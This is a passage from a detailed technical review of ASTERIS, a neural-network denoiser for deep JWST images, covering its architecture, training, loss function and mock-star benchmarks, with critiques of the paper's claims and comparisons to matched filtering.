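This split is the closest match in the paper for the "photometric adaptive screening mechanism" that Tsinghua University credits in its press release, a term the paper doesn't use. A team member told the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily that the mechanism directs the model towards extracting faint signals, which is the stated purpose of the 3σ threshold. "Photometric" refers to brightness, and the threshold adapts to the noise measured in the data. According to the press release, however, the mechanism also distinguishes noise from the light of faint stars and galaxies. The threshold can't do that, because both lie mostly below 3σ, so the network has to separate them.

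### Putting different exposures on one scale

Before the faint part enters the network, the software converts every value $X_i$ to a Z-score:

$$Z_i=\frac{X_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the median of the images and σ is their standard deviation. If the median is 0.10 and σ is 0.02, a pixel of 0.13 becomes 1.5. After denoising, the software multiplies by σ and adds μ to restore the original units.

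This conversion lets one network handle data from different filters and observing programmes. JOF exposures last about 46 minutes and GLIMPSE exposures at most 14, so with the same filter and sky background, the noise in a JOF exposure is lower by a factor of about 1.8. After conversion, the noise in both has a scatter of about 1.

But the conversion also means that the network's prior for the number of sources at each brightness is in units of noise, not magnitudes. A source with a Z-score of 1 in a JOF exposure is fainter than one with the same score in GLIMPSE, and fainter galaxies are more numerous. A network trained on both learns a compromise, so it is presumably slightly too likely to reject faint sources in the deeper data and slightly too likely to accept them in the shallower data.

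### The network

ASTERIS uses a 3D U-Net, a common neural network design. The first half, the encoder, repeatedly shrinks the cube while increasing the number of channels. Each channel maps where one learned pattern occurs, such as a compact spot or a gradual change in brightness. Shrinking lets small filters cover more sky. After three halvings, for example, a patch of 128 × 128 pixels becomes a grid of 16 × 16 cells, and a filter three cells wide spans almost an arcsecond. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the maps back to full size.

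Shrinking loses fine detail, including the exact positions of stars. U-Nets preserve this detail with skip connections, which copy the maps from each encoder level directly to the matching decoder level. The decoder can then combine broad information about the background with detailed information about individual pixels.

The network's basic filters cover 3 × 3 × 3 values, or nine neighbouring pixels in each of three adjacent exposures. These filters let the network respond more strongly to a faint spot that appears in the same place in all three exposures than to an equally bright spot in only one. The encoder appears to halve the exposure axis too, which would explain why the network accepts only even numbers of exposures.

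Filters like these combine only nearby values, but a stripe or a patch of scattered light can extend across hundreds of pixels. Guo and colleagues therefore added two kinds of blocks from Restormer, a photo-restoration network that Zamir and others published in 2022, and extended the blocks from two dimensions to three.

One of these is an attention block. In an ordinary transformer, attention compares every position with every other. A cube of 8 × 128 × 128 has 131,072 positions, which would require about 17 billion comparisons. Restormer compares channels instead. From the channels, the block computes three arrays, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, each with one row per channel and one column per position in the cube. It then calculates

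$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\alpha}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

where α is a learned scale. Each entry of $QK^{\mathsf T}$ multiplies one channel's row in $Q$ by another's row in $K$, position by position, and adds up the products over the whole cube. The total is large if the two patterns tend to occur in the same places. The softmax function turns these totals into weights that sum to one, and each new channel is a weighted mixture of the old ones. With 48 channels, say, the block needs only 2,304 weights.

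The number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the image, so the network can denoise patches 800 pixels wide after training on patches 128 pixels wide.

In this block, a distant pixel affects the result only through totals for the entire cube. The block can therefore adjust to the general character of the background in a patch, but it can't match one particular pixel with another on the far side. To follow a stripe across the image, the network also has to rely on the coarse levels of the U-Net. Guan and colleagues overstate what the block does when they write that it lets each position interact directly with all the others.

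The other block taken from Restormer is a gate. It computes two sets of maps and multiplies them, so values near zero in one set suppress the corresponding features in the other. Most of any patch is empty sky, and according to Guo and colleagues, the gate lets later layers focus on the most informative features. Another attention block near the output combines information from across the exposures and the image. The network then averages its eight denoised frames into one image.

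The names of these blocks can be misleading. In Restormer, the "Dconv" in the attention block's full name stands for depth-wise convolution, a filter that treats each channel separately. Guo and colleagues expand the block's abbreviation, MDTA, as "Multi-Deconvolved-Head-Transposed-Attention", but ASTERIS doesn't perform deconvolution, which to astronomers means removing the telescope's blur to sharpen an image.

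Finally, the software restores the original units and adds the median-stacked bright part. On four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, denoising a stack of eight 1650 × 1650 exposures takes about 18.1 seconds. At that rate, the JOF, with 20 million pixels in each of 14 filters, would take roughly half an hour.

### Training data

Training requires at least 16 exposures of the same field, eight for the input and eight for the target. No exposure can belong to both sets, because *Noise2Noise* training requires the noise in the two sets to be independent.

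Guo and colleagues used public data from five JWST programmes. The exposure lengths below are calculated from the total times and numbers of exposures in their supplement.

| Data set | Exposures per filter | Length of one exposure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE (programme 3293) | 48–168 | 12–14 minutes | Training and tests |
| JOF (programmes 1210 and 3215) | 12–60 | 46 minutes | Training and galaxy search |
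| Ultra Deep Field Medium Band Survey (programme 1963) | 24 | 19 minutes | Training |
| Medium Bands, Mega Science (programme 4111) | 8–16 | 9 minutes | Tests only |

NIRCam has eight detectors for short wavelengths and two for long ones, each covering a different patch of sky. For GLIMPSE images in the F115W filter, the team trained the network on images from five of the short-wavelength detectors and reserved those from the other three for testing. The training data excluded the test images but included GLIMPSE's F150W and F200W images from all eight short-wavelength detectors. Because GLIMPSE observed a single field, those images covered the same areas of sky as the test images and would have shown many of the same galaxies.

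The researchers trained one model for filters below 2.5 μm and another for filters above, because the two kinds of detectors differ. For example, the short-wavelength detectors have pixels about 0.031 arcseconds wide, and the long-wavelength ones about 0.063. When software resamples both to 0.04 arcseconds, each long-wavelength pixel spreads over about two and a half new ones, so neighbouring pixels share much more of their noise than in short-wavelength images. A network trained on one kind of data would learn noise patterns that don't match the other.

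The training set consists of 60,000 pairs of cubes. Each cube has 8 × 128 × 128 values and covers a square of sky 5.12 arcseconds wide. The network processes 12 pairs at a time and adjusts its parameters after each batch, or 5,000 times per epoch (one pass through the data). Both models converged within ten epochs. Training each model took about 26 hours on four A100 GPUs.

Besides redrawing the exposures for each patch before every epoch, the software rotates and flips the cubes at random. It also subtracts the median from each pair, so that differences in the local background level don't interfere with learning the sources. The redrawing, rotating and flipping are meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning general rules. Reshuffling has limited benefit, however, because sixteen exposures can be divided into two sets of eight in 12,870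 ways but still contain only 16 independent samples of the noise.

Overfitting matters most for the JOF, because the team both trained on this field and searched it for distant galaxies. A network that memorised part of the field would tend to reproduce the average of all the target exposures, including its remaining noise, and a chance peak in that noise could look like a real galaxy. Ten passes over 60,000 varied pairs make extensive memorisation unlikely. The network also performed well on images outside the training set, but those tests can't rule out memorisation in the JOF itself. The direct check would be to search the JOF with a model trained only on other fields and compare the resulting list of galaxies with the team's.

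### What the network minimises

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{avg}}+0.125\,\mathcal L_{\text{frame}}$$

With $\hat X_i$ for the network's eight output frames and $Y_i$ for the eight target exposures, the terms are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{avg}}=\left\|\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\hat X_i-\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}Y_i\right\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{frame}}=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left\|\hat X_i-Y_i\right\|_1$$

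The average loss takes the difference between the average output and the average target, squares it in each pixel and adds up the results. The frame loss compares each output frame with one target exposure and adds up the absolute differences.

The supplement has $X_i$, its symbol for the input exposures, in place of $\hat X_i$. Taken literally, the formula would compare two sets of noisy exposures, and the network's output would not affect the result. The caption to the paper's overview diagram makes clear that the loss is meant to compare the network's output with the targets. Guan and colleagues, who built on ASTERIS, describe the loss in the same way and give the same ratio between the terms, but they call the frame loss a "smooth L1" loss, which squares small differences and takes the absolute value only of large ones.

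Guo and colleagues say the average loss improves completeness by reducing background fluctuations that would otherwise hide faint sources. They credit the frame loss with improving purity, since outliers affect a median less than a mean. The one-pixel example in the previous section fits this explanation, because absolute error dimmed a doubtful source more than squared error did.

The frame loss also forces every frame to be a good image in its own right. The average loss depends only on the sum of the eight frames, so it doesn't change if one frame is too bright and another too dim by the same amount, but the frame loss increases. Because the software assigns the target exposures at random, all eight frames would ideally be identical. Averaging them at the end therefore can't reduce noise the way averaging eight independent exposures does, so nearly all the denoising has to happen inside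 the network.

For a small error common to all the frames, the average loss counts about 20 times as much as the frame loss. If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1 and the output is wrong by a small amount δ in every frame, the average loss rises by $\delta^2$ per pixel. The frame loss rises by about $\delta^2/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or $0.4\,\delta^2$, which the factor of 0.125 reduces to $0.05\,\delta^2$. ASTERIS is therefore mainly a squared-error method, so the *Noise2Noise* guarantee that noisy targets are as good as clean ones still holds approximately.

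The press release describes a strategy of "inter-frame median, intra-frame average". This clearly refers to the two terms of the loss, although it sounds like a way of combining exposures. Guangming Daily calls it a joint optimisation strategy and gives the Chinese phrase as 分时中位,全时平均, roughly "median for each time, average over all times". The English version has "inter" and "intra" the wrong way round, because the median applies within individual frames and the average across them. ASTERIS separately takes a median between frames, but only to stack the bright part, which involves no training.

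### Changing the loss and the threshold

To test how much these choices matter, Guo and colleagues retrained the network with different settings and counted the artificial stars each version recovered. They scored each version on completeness, purity and the F-score, which combines the two.

The team first varied the weight of the frame loss. Weights ten times smaller and ten times larger than 0.125 gave similar F-scores, and every version within this range did better than those trained with only one of the terms. By the calculation above, the average loss counts between 2 and 200 times as much as the frame loss across this range. The network benefits from both terms but isn't sensitive to the balance between them. Because the team chose 0.125 by trial to balance completeness and purity, this makes the result more likely to carry over to new data than if it depended on one finely tuned value.

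During training, the loss fell in two sharp drops, each followed by a plateau. The researchers suggest that the network learned broad structures first and fine detail later, as other image networks do. If so, stopping the training too soon could produce an image with a smooth background but without its faintest compact sources.

The 3σ threshold proved more important. Without clipping, completeness and purity were both much worse, because squared error gives bright pixels too much influence. A 1% error in a 1,000σ pixel is 10σ, which, when squared, counts as much as 100 background pixels that are each wrong by 1σ. The network then reduces its error most easily by reproducing bright stars more exactly, which doesn't help reveal faint galaxies.

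The team tried to solve this problem without clipping by replacing the average loss with a Poisson loss, which comes from the statistics of counting photons. For a predicted count $\hat g$ and a target count $g$, and leaving out terms that don't affect training, this loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal L=\hat g-g\log\hat g,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat g}=1-\frac{g}{\hat g}=\frac{\hat g-g}{\hat g}$$

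The slope determines how strongly an error changes the network. An error of 1 gives a slope of 0.1 where the prediction is 10 but only 0.001 where it is 1,000, so errors in bright pixels no longer have an outsized effect. The Poisson formula and weighting errors by flux both improved the results, but clipping at 3σ gave better completeness and purity than either. One possible reason is that the Poisson formula is meant for photon counts, which are never negative, while about half the empty pixels in a background-subtracted image are below zero.

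Clipping at 2σ left more outliers in the finished images than clipping at 3σ, because more pixels in bright regions bypassed the network and kept their noise. Even in an empty patch of sky with Gaussian noise, about 370 of the 16,384 pixels exceed 2σ in any one exposure, compared with 22 at 3σ. Clipping at 5σ gave slightly lower purity than 3σ.

These comparisons used the same kind of artificial stars as the main benchmark, so using them to pick the best settings may slightly inflate the benchmark results. None of the comparisons replaced the attention blocks with ordinary filters, so it is unclear how much of the network's performance depends on attention and how much on the loss, the clipping and the use of eight separate exposures.

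### Shuffling the exposures

The order of the exposures does not affect an ordinary average, but the design of ASTERIS does not guarantee the same for its output. Its filters treat the third and fourth exposures as neighbours and the first and eighth as far apart, although the numbering is arbitrary. If the order did affect the output, rearranging the same exposures could make faint galaxies appear or disappear.

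Guo and colleagues ran the network on the same artificial stars with the eight exposures in five other orders. The completeness and purity curves hardly changed, and neither did the number of stars found at each magnitude. They also compared two orders on real GLIMPSE images in the F090W filter, one of a randomly chosen area and one of a crowded area, and again judged the output to be robust. Five orders are a tiny sample of the 40,320 possible, but they would probably have revealed a strong dependence on order. The network most likely learned to ignore the order during training, when the software repeatedly drew the exposures at random.

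## Tests with artificial sources

Nobody knows exactly which faint stars and galaxies a patch of sky contains, so astronomers test a detection method by adding artificial ones, called mock sources, to real images and counting how many the method finds. Guo and colleagues added 50,000 mock stars to JWST exposures, and their main reported gain, one magnitude, comes from this test.

### Completeness, purity and F-score

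Completeness is the share of mock sources that the software finds. Purity is the share of its detections that match a mock source. (The main text of the paper has this right, but the supplement mistakenly defines purity as the share of detections that are false.) The F-score combines the two:

$$F=\frac{2\times\text{completeness}\times\text{purity}}{\text{completeness}+\text{purity}}$$

The F-score is the harmonic mean of completeness and purity, so it is low if either is low. Software that flagged every speck in an image might reach a completeness of 100% and a purity of 10%, but its F-score would be only 0.18.

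A cleaner-looking image can score worse on all three measures. Suppose an image contains 100 mock stars. In the plain stack, the software lists 80 objects, of which 72 match a mock star. Completeness is 72%, purity 90% and the F-score 0.80. A denoising program then halves the background noise, but it also erases nine faint stars and turns some clumps of noise into smooth dots. The software now lists 90 objects, of which 63 match. Completeness falls to 63%, purity to 70% and the F-score to 0.66.

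Completeness and purity both normally fall as sources get fainter. The 90% completeness limit is the magnitude at which a method still finds nine in ten mock stars, and ASTERIS's gain is the difference between its limit and the plain stack's. Purity limits work the same way, except that a false detection has no true magnitude, so it has to be counted at the magnitude the software measures for it.

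### The 50,000 mock stars

Guo and colleagues took the background for the test from GLIMPSE's 168 exposures in the F115W filter, using images from A3, one of the three detectors they had reserved for testing. They chose a 128 × 128 pixel region where Source Extractor, a standard program for finding objects in astronomical images, had found no sources.

The team then ran 2,000 trials. In each one, the software drew eight of the 168 exposures at random and added 25 isolated mock stars to the chosen region. It generated the stars with STPSF, a program that models the blur from JWST's optics. Their magnitudes ranged from 27.5 to 31.5, with more faint stars than bright ones. The distribution of magnitudes followed a cubic curve fitted to the sources detected in the JOF.

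The faintest of these stars are too faint to detect. If a 5σ depth of 31 magnitudes takes four days of exposure, the √M rule gives a depth of about 28.9 for eight GLIMPSE exposures totaling 1.9 hours. A star of magnitude 31.5 would then have an S/N of only 0.4. Including such stars ensures the test covers the whole range over which completeness falls.

The design has several good features. The noise is real, including any leftover stripes and scattered light, and the team knows where every star is. The network also never trained on GLIMPSE's F115W images from this detector, although it did train on JOF images that the same detector took through the same filter. GLIMPSE was one of the four observing programmes that supplied the training data, so Guo is wrong to call them "other" programmes.

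The 2,000 trials are less independent than the paper suggests, mainly because they reuse exposures. The 168 exposures make only 21 sets of eight without reuse, so each exposure appears in about 95 trials. The paper also overstates the number of possible sets of eight, giving about 6 × 10¹⁵ instead of 1.3 × 10¹³. Random error is probably still small, because the stars fall in many different places, but the main test covers only one patch of sky about five arcseconds wide.

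The mock stars should also be easier to find than real ones. The team added them after aligning the exposures, so each mock star presumably sits in exactly the same position in all eight. Real exposures have small alignment errors, and resampling blurs real stars slightly. The alignment errors could hurt ASTERIS more than they hurt simple averaging, because it relies on patterns that repeat from one exposure to the next.

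### The results

Guo and colleagues compared ASTERIS with six other methods:

- plain stacking, which averages the eight exposures after rejecting values more than 3σ from the rest
- Gaussian smoothing of the stack, with a kernel whose standard deviation is one pixel
- BM3D, the conventional patch-matching filter, applied to the stack
- BM4D, a version of BM3D for three-dimensional data, applied to the eight exposures before averaging
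- *Neighbor2Neighbor*, applied to the stack
- *Noise2Noise*, applied either to the stack or to each exposure before averaging

They built the *Noise2Noise* network from Restormer, which also supplied the attention blocks for ASTERIS. The paper plots F-scores for all the methods but gives numerical gains only for ASTERIS and *Noise2Noise*. In the table below, the *Noise2Noise* figures for purity and F-score come from subtracting one published gain from another.

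| Limit | Gain of *Noise2Noise* over plain stacking | Gain of ASTERIS over plain stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 magnitudes | About 1.0 |
| 90% purity | About 0.5 | More than 1.5 |
| F-score of 0.9 | About 0.3 | About 1.7 |

Detecting sources one magnitude fainter by plain stacking takes 6.3 times the exposure time, so ASTERIS found as large a share of isolated point sources in eight exposures as plain stacking would find in about 50.

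The F-score gain is larger than the completeness gain because of false detections. At the magnitudes where each method finds 90% of the stars, the plain stack's purity is below 90%, ASTERIS's purity is above 90%, or both. The 1.7-magnitude figure therefore depends heavily on the number of false detections in the plain stack, which is sensitive to the detection software's settings.

ASTERIS improved both completeness and purity. This answers the most obvious worry about a neural network, that it finds more sources only by inventing them, because turning more noise into stars would have lowered purity. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on a larger GLIMPSE field with a more complicated background, masking out the bright sources, and report similar improvements. Any real faint source that the mask missed would have counted as a false detection because it matched no mock star, so the true purity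 in this test may be somewhat higher than measured.

It is less clear why ASTERIS did so much better than *Noise2Noise*. The team says this is because *Noise2Noise* uses only neighbouring pixels, whereas ASTERIS also compares exposures. But the two methods may differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues don't say what data they trained the *Noise2Noise* network on or whether they removed bright pixels first. Clipping at 3σ made a large difference to ASTERIS, so a difference in clipping could explain part of the gap.

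A version of ASTERIS that takes only four exposures gained 0.7 magnitudes at 90% completeness instead of 1.0. The team attributes the smaller gain to having fewer exposures to compare. This is plausible because a method that only combined neighbouring pixels better would raise the S/N by about the same factor however many exposures went into the stack.

The researchers also gave the eight-exposure version eight copies of the same exposure, and the output contained many false sources. This is weaker evidence that the network compares exposures, because a network that only averaged its input and then classified peaks as real or noise would make the same mistake. Eight copies of one exposure average to an image with √8, or about 2.8, times as much noise as the average of eight different exposures, and such a network would have been trained on images with much smaller noise peaks.

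### The detection settings

Source Extractor searched every method's output with the same settings. It counted any group of at least eight connected pixels more than 0.5σ above the background as a detection. Detections within one pixel of a mock star counted as true, and all others counted as false.

The threshold of 0.5σ is much lower than astronomers usually set. The same team used 1.3σ in the JOF. In Gaussian noise, 31% of pixels exceed 0.5σ, or about 5,000 of the 16,384 in the test region. The team chose this low threshold to register as many sources as possible and so measure completeness better.

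The same settings may be stricter on the original image than on the denoised one. Source Extractor can smooth an image with a small filter before looking for connected pixels, but it still sets its threshold from the noise in the unsmoothed image. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the standard filter reduces it from σ to 0.375σ, so a threshold of 0.5σ equals 1.3 times the remaining noise. A denoised image is already smooth, so the filter changes it much less and the threshold stays closer to 0.5 times the noise. The paper doesn't state whether the filter was on.

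Raising a detection threshold normally improves purity but reduces completeness, and lowering it does the reverse. ASTERIS beat the plain stack on both, so changing the stack's threshold would not normally let it match ASTERIS on both measures.

The exception is a threshold so low for the stack that raising it would improve both measures, which could be the case at 0.5σ. The software can group bright noise pixels with a faint star next to them and so shift the star's measured position. If the shift exceeds one pixel, the test counts the detected star as both a missed star and a false detection. A higher threshold would separate the star from the surrounding noise. ASTERIS leaves a smoother background, so this problem should affect stars in its images less.

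A fairer test would tune the settings separately for each method so that all produced the same number of false detections, and then compare completeness. Guo and colleagues had the data for this comparison but report only one setting.

### Sharpness and brightness

Denoising can blur an image, so the team also measured the PSF in the output of each method. They extracted it with the program PSFEx and averaged its brightness at each radius from the centre. They then compared the resulting profiles with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. There was no significant difference between ASTERIS and plain stacking (p = 0.9). For *Noise2Noise*, p was below 0.05, which the team interprets as a loss of sharpness.

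A high p-value can also mean that a test is too weak to detect a difference. With 20 points in each profile, for example, the cumulative distributions would have to differ by about 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, for p to fall below 0.05. The test also assumes random, independent samples, but points along a smooth profile are neither random nor independent. The *Noise2Noise* result shows that the test can detect some blurring, but comparing the widths directly would have been more informative.

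The result is also better evidence about bright stars than about faint ones. PSFEx needs well-detected stars, and the brightest pixels of such stars bypass the network. A bright star's core would therefore keep its shape even if the network blurred everything it processed.

To check brightness, the team measured the light within 0.14 arcseconds of each mock star's true position. They found no systematic error in the ASTERIS images, and slightly better precision for faint stars than in the plain stack. The lack of systematic error is reassuring, because the one-pixel example showed how a denoising network can make doubtful sources too faint. Some dimming could still go undetected, because a star whose measured light totals zero or less has no magnitude. A comparison in magnitudes therefore tends to leave out the stars that come out faintest.

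Precision improved only slightly, which is surprising. If ASTERIS reduced the noise everywhere by a factor of 2.5, the measured brightness of faint stars would scatter about 2.5 times less. The small gain suggests that the network smooths empty sky much more than it corrects the pixels under a faint star. Such smoothing can still help detection by removing false peaks, but an S/N calculated from the smoother background would then overstate how accurately the image records a star's light.

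### The matched filter

None of the methods in the comparison is a proper matched filter, the standard tool for finding stars in noise. A matched filter compares the pixels around each position with the shape a star would have there. Zackay and Ofek (2015), in *How to coadd images?*, derive it by asking how much more probable the observed pixels are if there is a star than if there isn't.

Suppose that a star of flux $f$ would put a share $\psi_j$ of its light into pixel $j$, and that each pixel has independent Gaussian noise σ. For observed values $I_j$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

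$$\ln\frac{P(I\mid\text{star})}{P(I\mid\text{no star})}=\frac{f}{\sigma^2}\sum_j\psi_jI_j-\frac{f^2}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\psi_j^2$$

The likelihood ratio depends on the data only through $\sum_j\psi_jI_j$, which adds up the pixels after weighting each by its expected share of the light. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test can find more stars at the same false-alarm rate than one that sets a threshold on this ratio. The flux $f$ only multiplies the sum, so the same weights are best for stars of every brightness. These weights raised the S/N of the five-pixel star in an earlier example by 25%.

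The best way to combine several exposures is to filter each with its own PSF and then add the results, weighted by their noise. Zackay and Ofek estimate that this makes ground-based surveys, where the PSF changes with the weather, between a few and 25 percent faster than other stacking methods do. JWST's PSF is much more stable, so filtering the finished stack should work almost as well.

The proof holds only under strict conditions, which Lang and Hogg (2020) list in *Principled point-source detection in collections of astronomical images*. The star must be isolated, the noise must be independent from pixel to pixel, and the astronomer must know the background and the PSF perfectly. Under these conditions, no neural network can find stars better than a matched filter. Any advantage ASTERIS has over a matched filter must therefore come from features of real data that break these conditions,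 such as stripes, scattered light or weak cosmic rays.

Such departures can matter greatly. Lang and Hogg calculate that a background only 0.05σ too high in each pixel can double the number of false detections at a 5σ threshold. A network that learned to remove such errors could substantially outperform a matched filter. The lack of a matched filter in the benchmark is a serious gap because comparing ASTERIS with one would measure that advantage.

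### How much a matched filter might gain

The closest method in the benchmark is Gaussian smoothing, because a Gaussian kernel roughly resembles a star. Lang and Hogg found that a Gaussian approximation usually keeps more than 97% of the S/N in images from a ground-based survey. But stars look much sharper in JWST's F115W images, with a core less than one pixel wide, so a kernel with a standard deviation of one pixel is too broad. The benchmark also combined this kernel with the 0.5σ threshold. By the standard formula for smooth random fields, Gaussian noise smoothed this way would have more than 200 separate patches above 0.5σ in the test region, compared with 25 mock stars.

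Source Extractor's own filter is another partial substitute. Zackay and Ofek list the program among those that use matched filtering, but how well its filter matches depends on the weights the user chooses. The program's rule requiring more than one connected pixel above the threshold makes detection worse. Lang and Hogg call this requirement "not necessary or useful", because it amounts to a higher threshold that varies with the shape of the source.

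Two invented stars give a sense of the numbers. One is centred on a pixel, which receives 35% of its light. The four pixels beside it receive 7% each, and the four at the diagonals 3% each. The other star sits on the corner where four pixels meet. These receive 15% each, and the eight pixels along their edges 1.5% each. For both stars, 83% of the light falls within the 0.14-arcsecond aperture, as in the team's PSF model. The table shows how many magnitudes of depth each method loses compared with a perfect matched filter, if the noise is independent:

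| Method | Star centred on a pixel | Star on a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Source Extractor's standard 3 × 3 filter | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gaussian kernel of one pixel | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Brightest pixel alone | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.14-arcsecond aperture | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The aperture does worst because most of its 38 pixels contain noise and very little starlight. Guo and colleagues used this aperture for their S/N comparison, in which ASTERIS reached a deeper 5σ limit than the other methods. On that measure, a matched filter could improve the plain stack by about a magnitude without any training. The team says that S/N doesn't fully capture the practical gain, and relies on completeness and purity instead.

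The filter seems to matter less. If Source Extractor's standard filter was on, a matched filter would improve the plain stack by only another 0.1 to 0.3 magnitudes, leaving ASTERIS ahead by 0.7 to 0.9. If it was off, ASTERIS's lead would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.9 magnitudes, depending on where the stars fell within their pixels. The small gain from *Noise2Noise* also suggests that combining neighbouring pixels more cleverly would help little. These estimates cover only the choice of filter, not any gain from a better threshold or from dropping the eight-pixel rule.

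There is also reason to doubt that ASTERIS could beat a well-tuned matched filter by a full magnitude. Doing so purely by reducing noise would require cutting the noise by a factor of 2.5, which means removing 84% of its variance. But most of the variance in F115W comes from the random arrival of sky photons, which no network can predict. The advantage is therefore probably well below one magnitude, and the detection settings probably account for some of the measured gain. Running a matched filter on the same 2,000 trials would show how large the advantage is.

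Even if a matched filter found as many stars as ASTERIS, ASTERIS would still have advantages for some purposes. The filter spreads each star's light over more pixels. The second part of *How to coadd images?* (2015) explains that astronomers therefore usually don't look at matched-filtered images, even though they are the best for detection. ASTERIS produces a sharp image that people can inspect and measure directly. A matched filter is also optimal for only one shape at a time, so finding galaxies of different sizes requires several filters.

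### Purity depends on how crowded the sky is

Purity depends on the field as well as the method. If a method makes the same number of false detections in two fields, its purity is lower in the field with fewer real sources to find.

The purity measured in the benchmark depends on how densely the stars were packed. The benchmark put 25 stars into a square 5.12 arcseconds wide, or about 3,400 per square arcminute. A method that found 90% of them with a purity of 90% would make 22.5 true detections and 2.5 false ones per trial. With a fifth as many stars, the same method would make 4.5 true detections and still 2.5 false ones, so its purity would drop to 64%.

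Merlin, Santini and Paris (2024), in *ASTRODEEP-JWST*, catalogued about half a million sources in six deep fields covering roughly 0.2 square degrees. That is about 700 sources per square arcminute, a fifth of the benchmark's 3,400. But most of those images are far too shallow to show the faintest mock stars, and fainter sources are more numerous, so the difference doesn't necessarily make the benchmark unrealistic.

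The JOF is a better guide to the deepest images. Guo and colleagues' catalogue from their denoised JOF images has source numbers up to at least 40,054. If the numbering has no gaps, that is about 4,400 detections per square arcminute, although an unknown share of them are false. The benchmark's density may therefore be about right for the deepest fields and several times too high for ordinary ones. A crowded test could also disadvantage ASTERIS, because a network trained on emptier images would too often remove faint stars as noise.

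The benchmark's purity is of very little use for judging whether detections of rare objects are reliable. The JOF has 162 candidate galaxies, or 18 per square arcminute, about 190 times fewer than the mock stars. A false detection must pass several further tests to become a candidate, including having a particular pattern of brightness across the filters. But ordinary nearby galaxies can sometimes pass the same tests, and a benchmark like this one would count them as true detections.

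## Tests against longer JWST exposures

Mock stars are idealised, so Guo and colleagues also tested ASTERIS on real objects. They gave it eight GLIMPSE exposures (1.9 hours) and compared the output with a plain stack of all 168 exposures of the same field (39.1 hours). Any real object that ASTERIS found should also appear in the longer stack, so a detection missing from that stack was probably noise.

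The long stack has 21 times the exposure time of the eight-exposure stack. By the √M rule, its noise is lower by a factor of √21, or 4.6, so it reaches 1.65 magnitudes deeper. The survey team's paper, *JWST's GLIMPSE* (Atek, Chisholm and colleagues, 2025), reports a 5σ depth of 30.87 magnitudes for the full F115W data, which implies about 29.2 for eight exposures. A source at 5σ in the long stack has an S/N of 1.1 in the short one. About one blank position in seven would look at least that bright by chance, so no method could reliably use eight exposures to find every source in the long stack.

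### A crowded field

GLIMPSE observed Abell S1063, a massive galaxy cluster whose gravity bends and magnifies the light of galaxies behind it. For the main test, the team chose a crowded patch near a bright source, where uneven background light makes faint objects hard to detect and measure. They ran Source Extractor with the same settings on every image. Guo reports these counts:

| Image | Sources | Share of the 169 |
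|---|---|---|
| Plain stack of 8 exposures | 50 | 30% |
| ASTERIS on 8 exposures | 97 | 57% |
| Plain stack of 168 exposures | 169 | 100% |

Guo and colleagues give 168 and 93 instead of 169 and 97, which makes little difference. ASTERIS nearly doubles the number of sources recovered from the same data but misses 72 of the 169, or 43%.

The counts also give a rough estimate of the gain in magnitudes. Between 8 and 168 exposures, the plain stack gets 1.65 magnitudes deeper and its count rises by a factor of 3.4. If the count rises at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of 2.1 per magnitude. ASTERIS's 97 sources then correspond to a gain of 0.9 magnitudes, and plain stacking would need about 42 exposures to find as many. The estimated gain is close to the 1.0 magnitude from the mock stars, and it comes from real objects with real alignment errors.

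However, the estimate depends on the √M rule. If the noise in any two exposures were 1% correlated, the long stack would be only 1.2 magnitudes deeper than the short one, and the gain would shrink to about 0.6 magnitudes.

The long stack isn't fully independent of the test either. GLIMPSE took only 168 exposures in this filter, so the long stack includes the eight used in the test. The noise in the two stacks therefore has a correlation of √(8/168), or 0.22, and a 3σ noise peak in the short stack adds an average of 0.65σ to the long one. That makes false matches slightly more likely. Leaving the eight exposures out of the long stack would have removed this correlation and reduced the stack's depth by only 0.03 magnitudes.

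More importantly, the paper doesn't count the detections in ASTERIS's eight-exposure image that have no match in the long stack. The test therefore measures completeness on real sources but not purity, which could have been measured from the same images. The long stack may also contain false detections. If a tenth of its 169 sources were noise and ASTERIS had found none of those, ASTERIS's true completeness would be 64% instead of 57%.

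The team compared the fluxes of matched sources in the ASTERIS image with those in the plain stack of the same eight exposures, and reports that ASTERIS preserves the fluxes. Comparing the newly recovered sources with the long stack would be a stricter test, because such faint objects are poorly measured in the eight-exposure stack.

### Spiral arms and a lensed arc

Counting sources says little about extended structures, such as the faint outer arms of a spiral galaxy. For these, the researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and others introduced in 2004. For an image $x$ and a reference $y$, it is

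$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance in brightness across pixels, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is large when the two images are bright and dim in the same places. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the formula stable in blank areas. Software usually calculates the index in small windows of the image and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and images with unrelated structure score much lower.

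The 168-exposure stack served as the reference. The SSIM for the arms of a spiral galaxy in the F090W filter was 0.37 for the plain eight-exposure stack and 0.67 for ASTERIS. In F115W, the SSIM for a gravitationally lensed arc (the stretched image of a distant galaxy) rose from 0.59 to 0.81 with ASTERIS, measured inside a 3σ outline.

Lower noise alone can produce such a rise. Suppose that an image equals the reference plus independent noise, and ignore the constants. The formula then reduces to

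$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_n^2/(2\sigma_s^2)}$$

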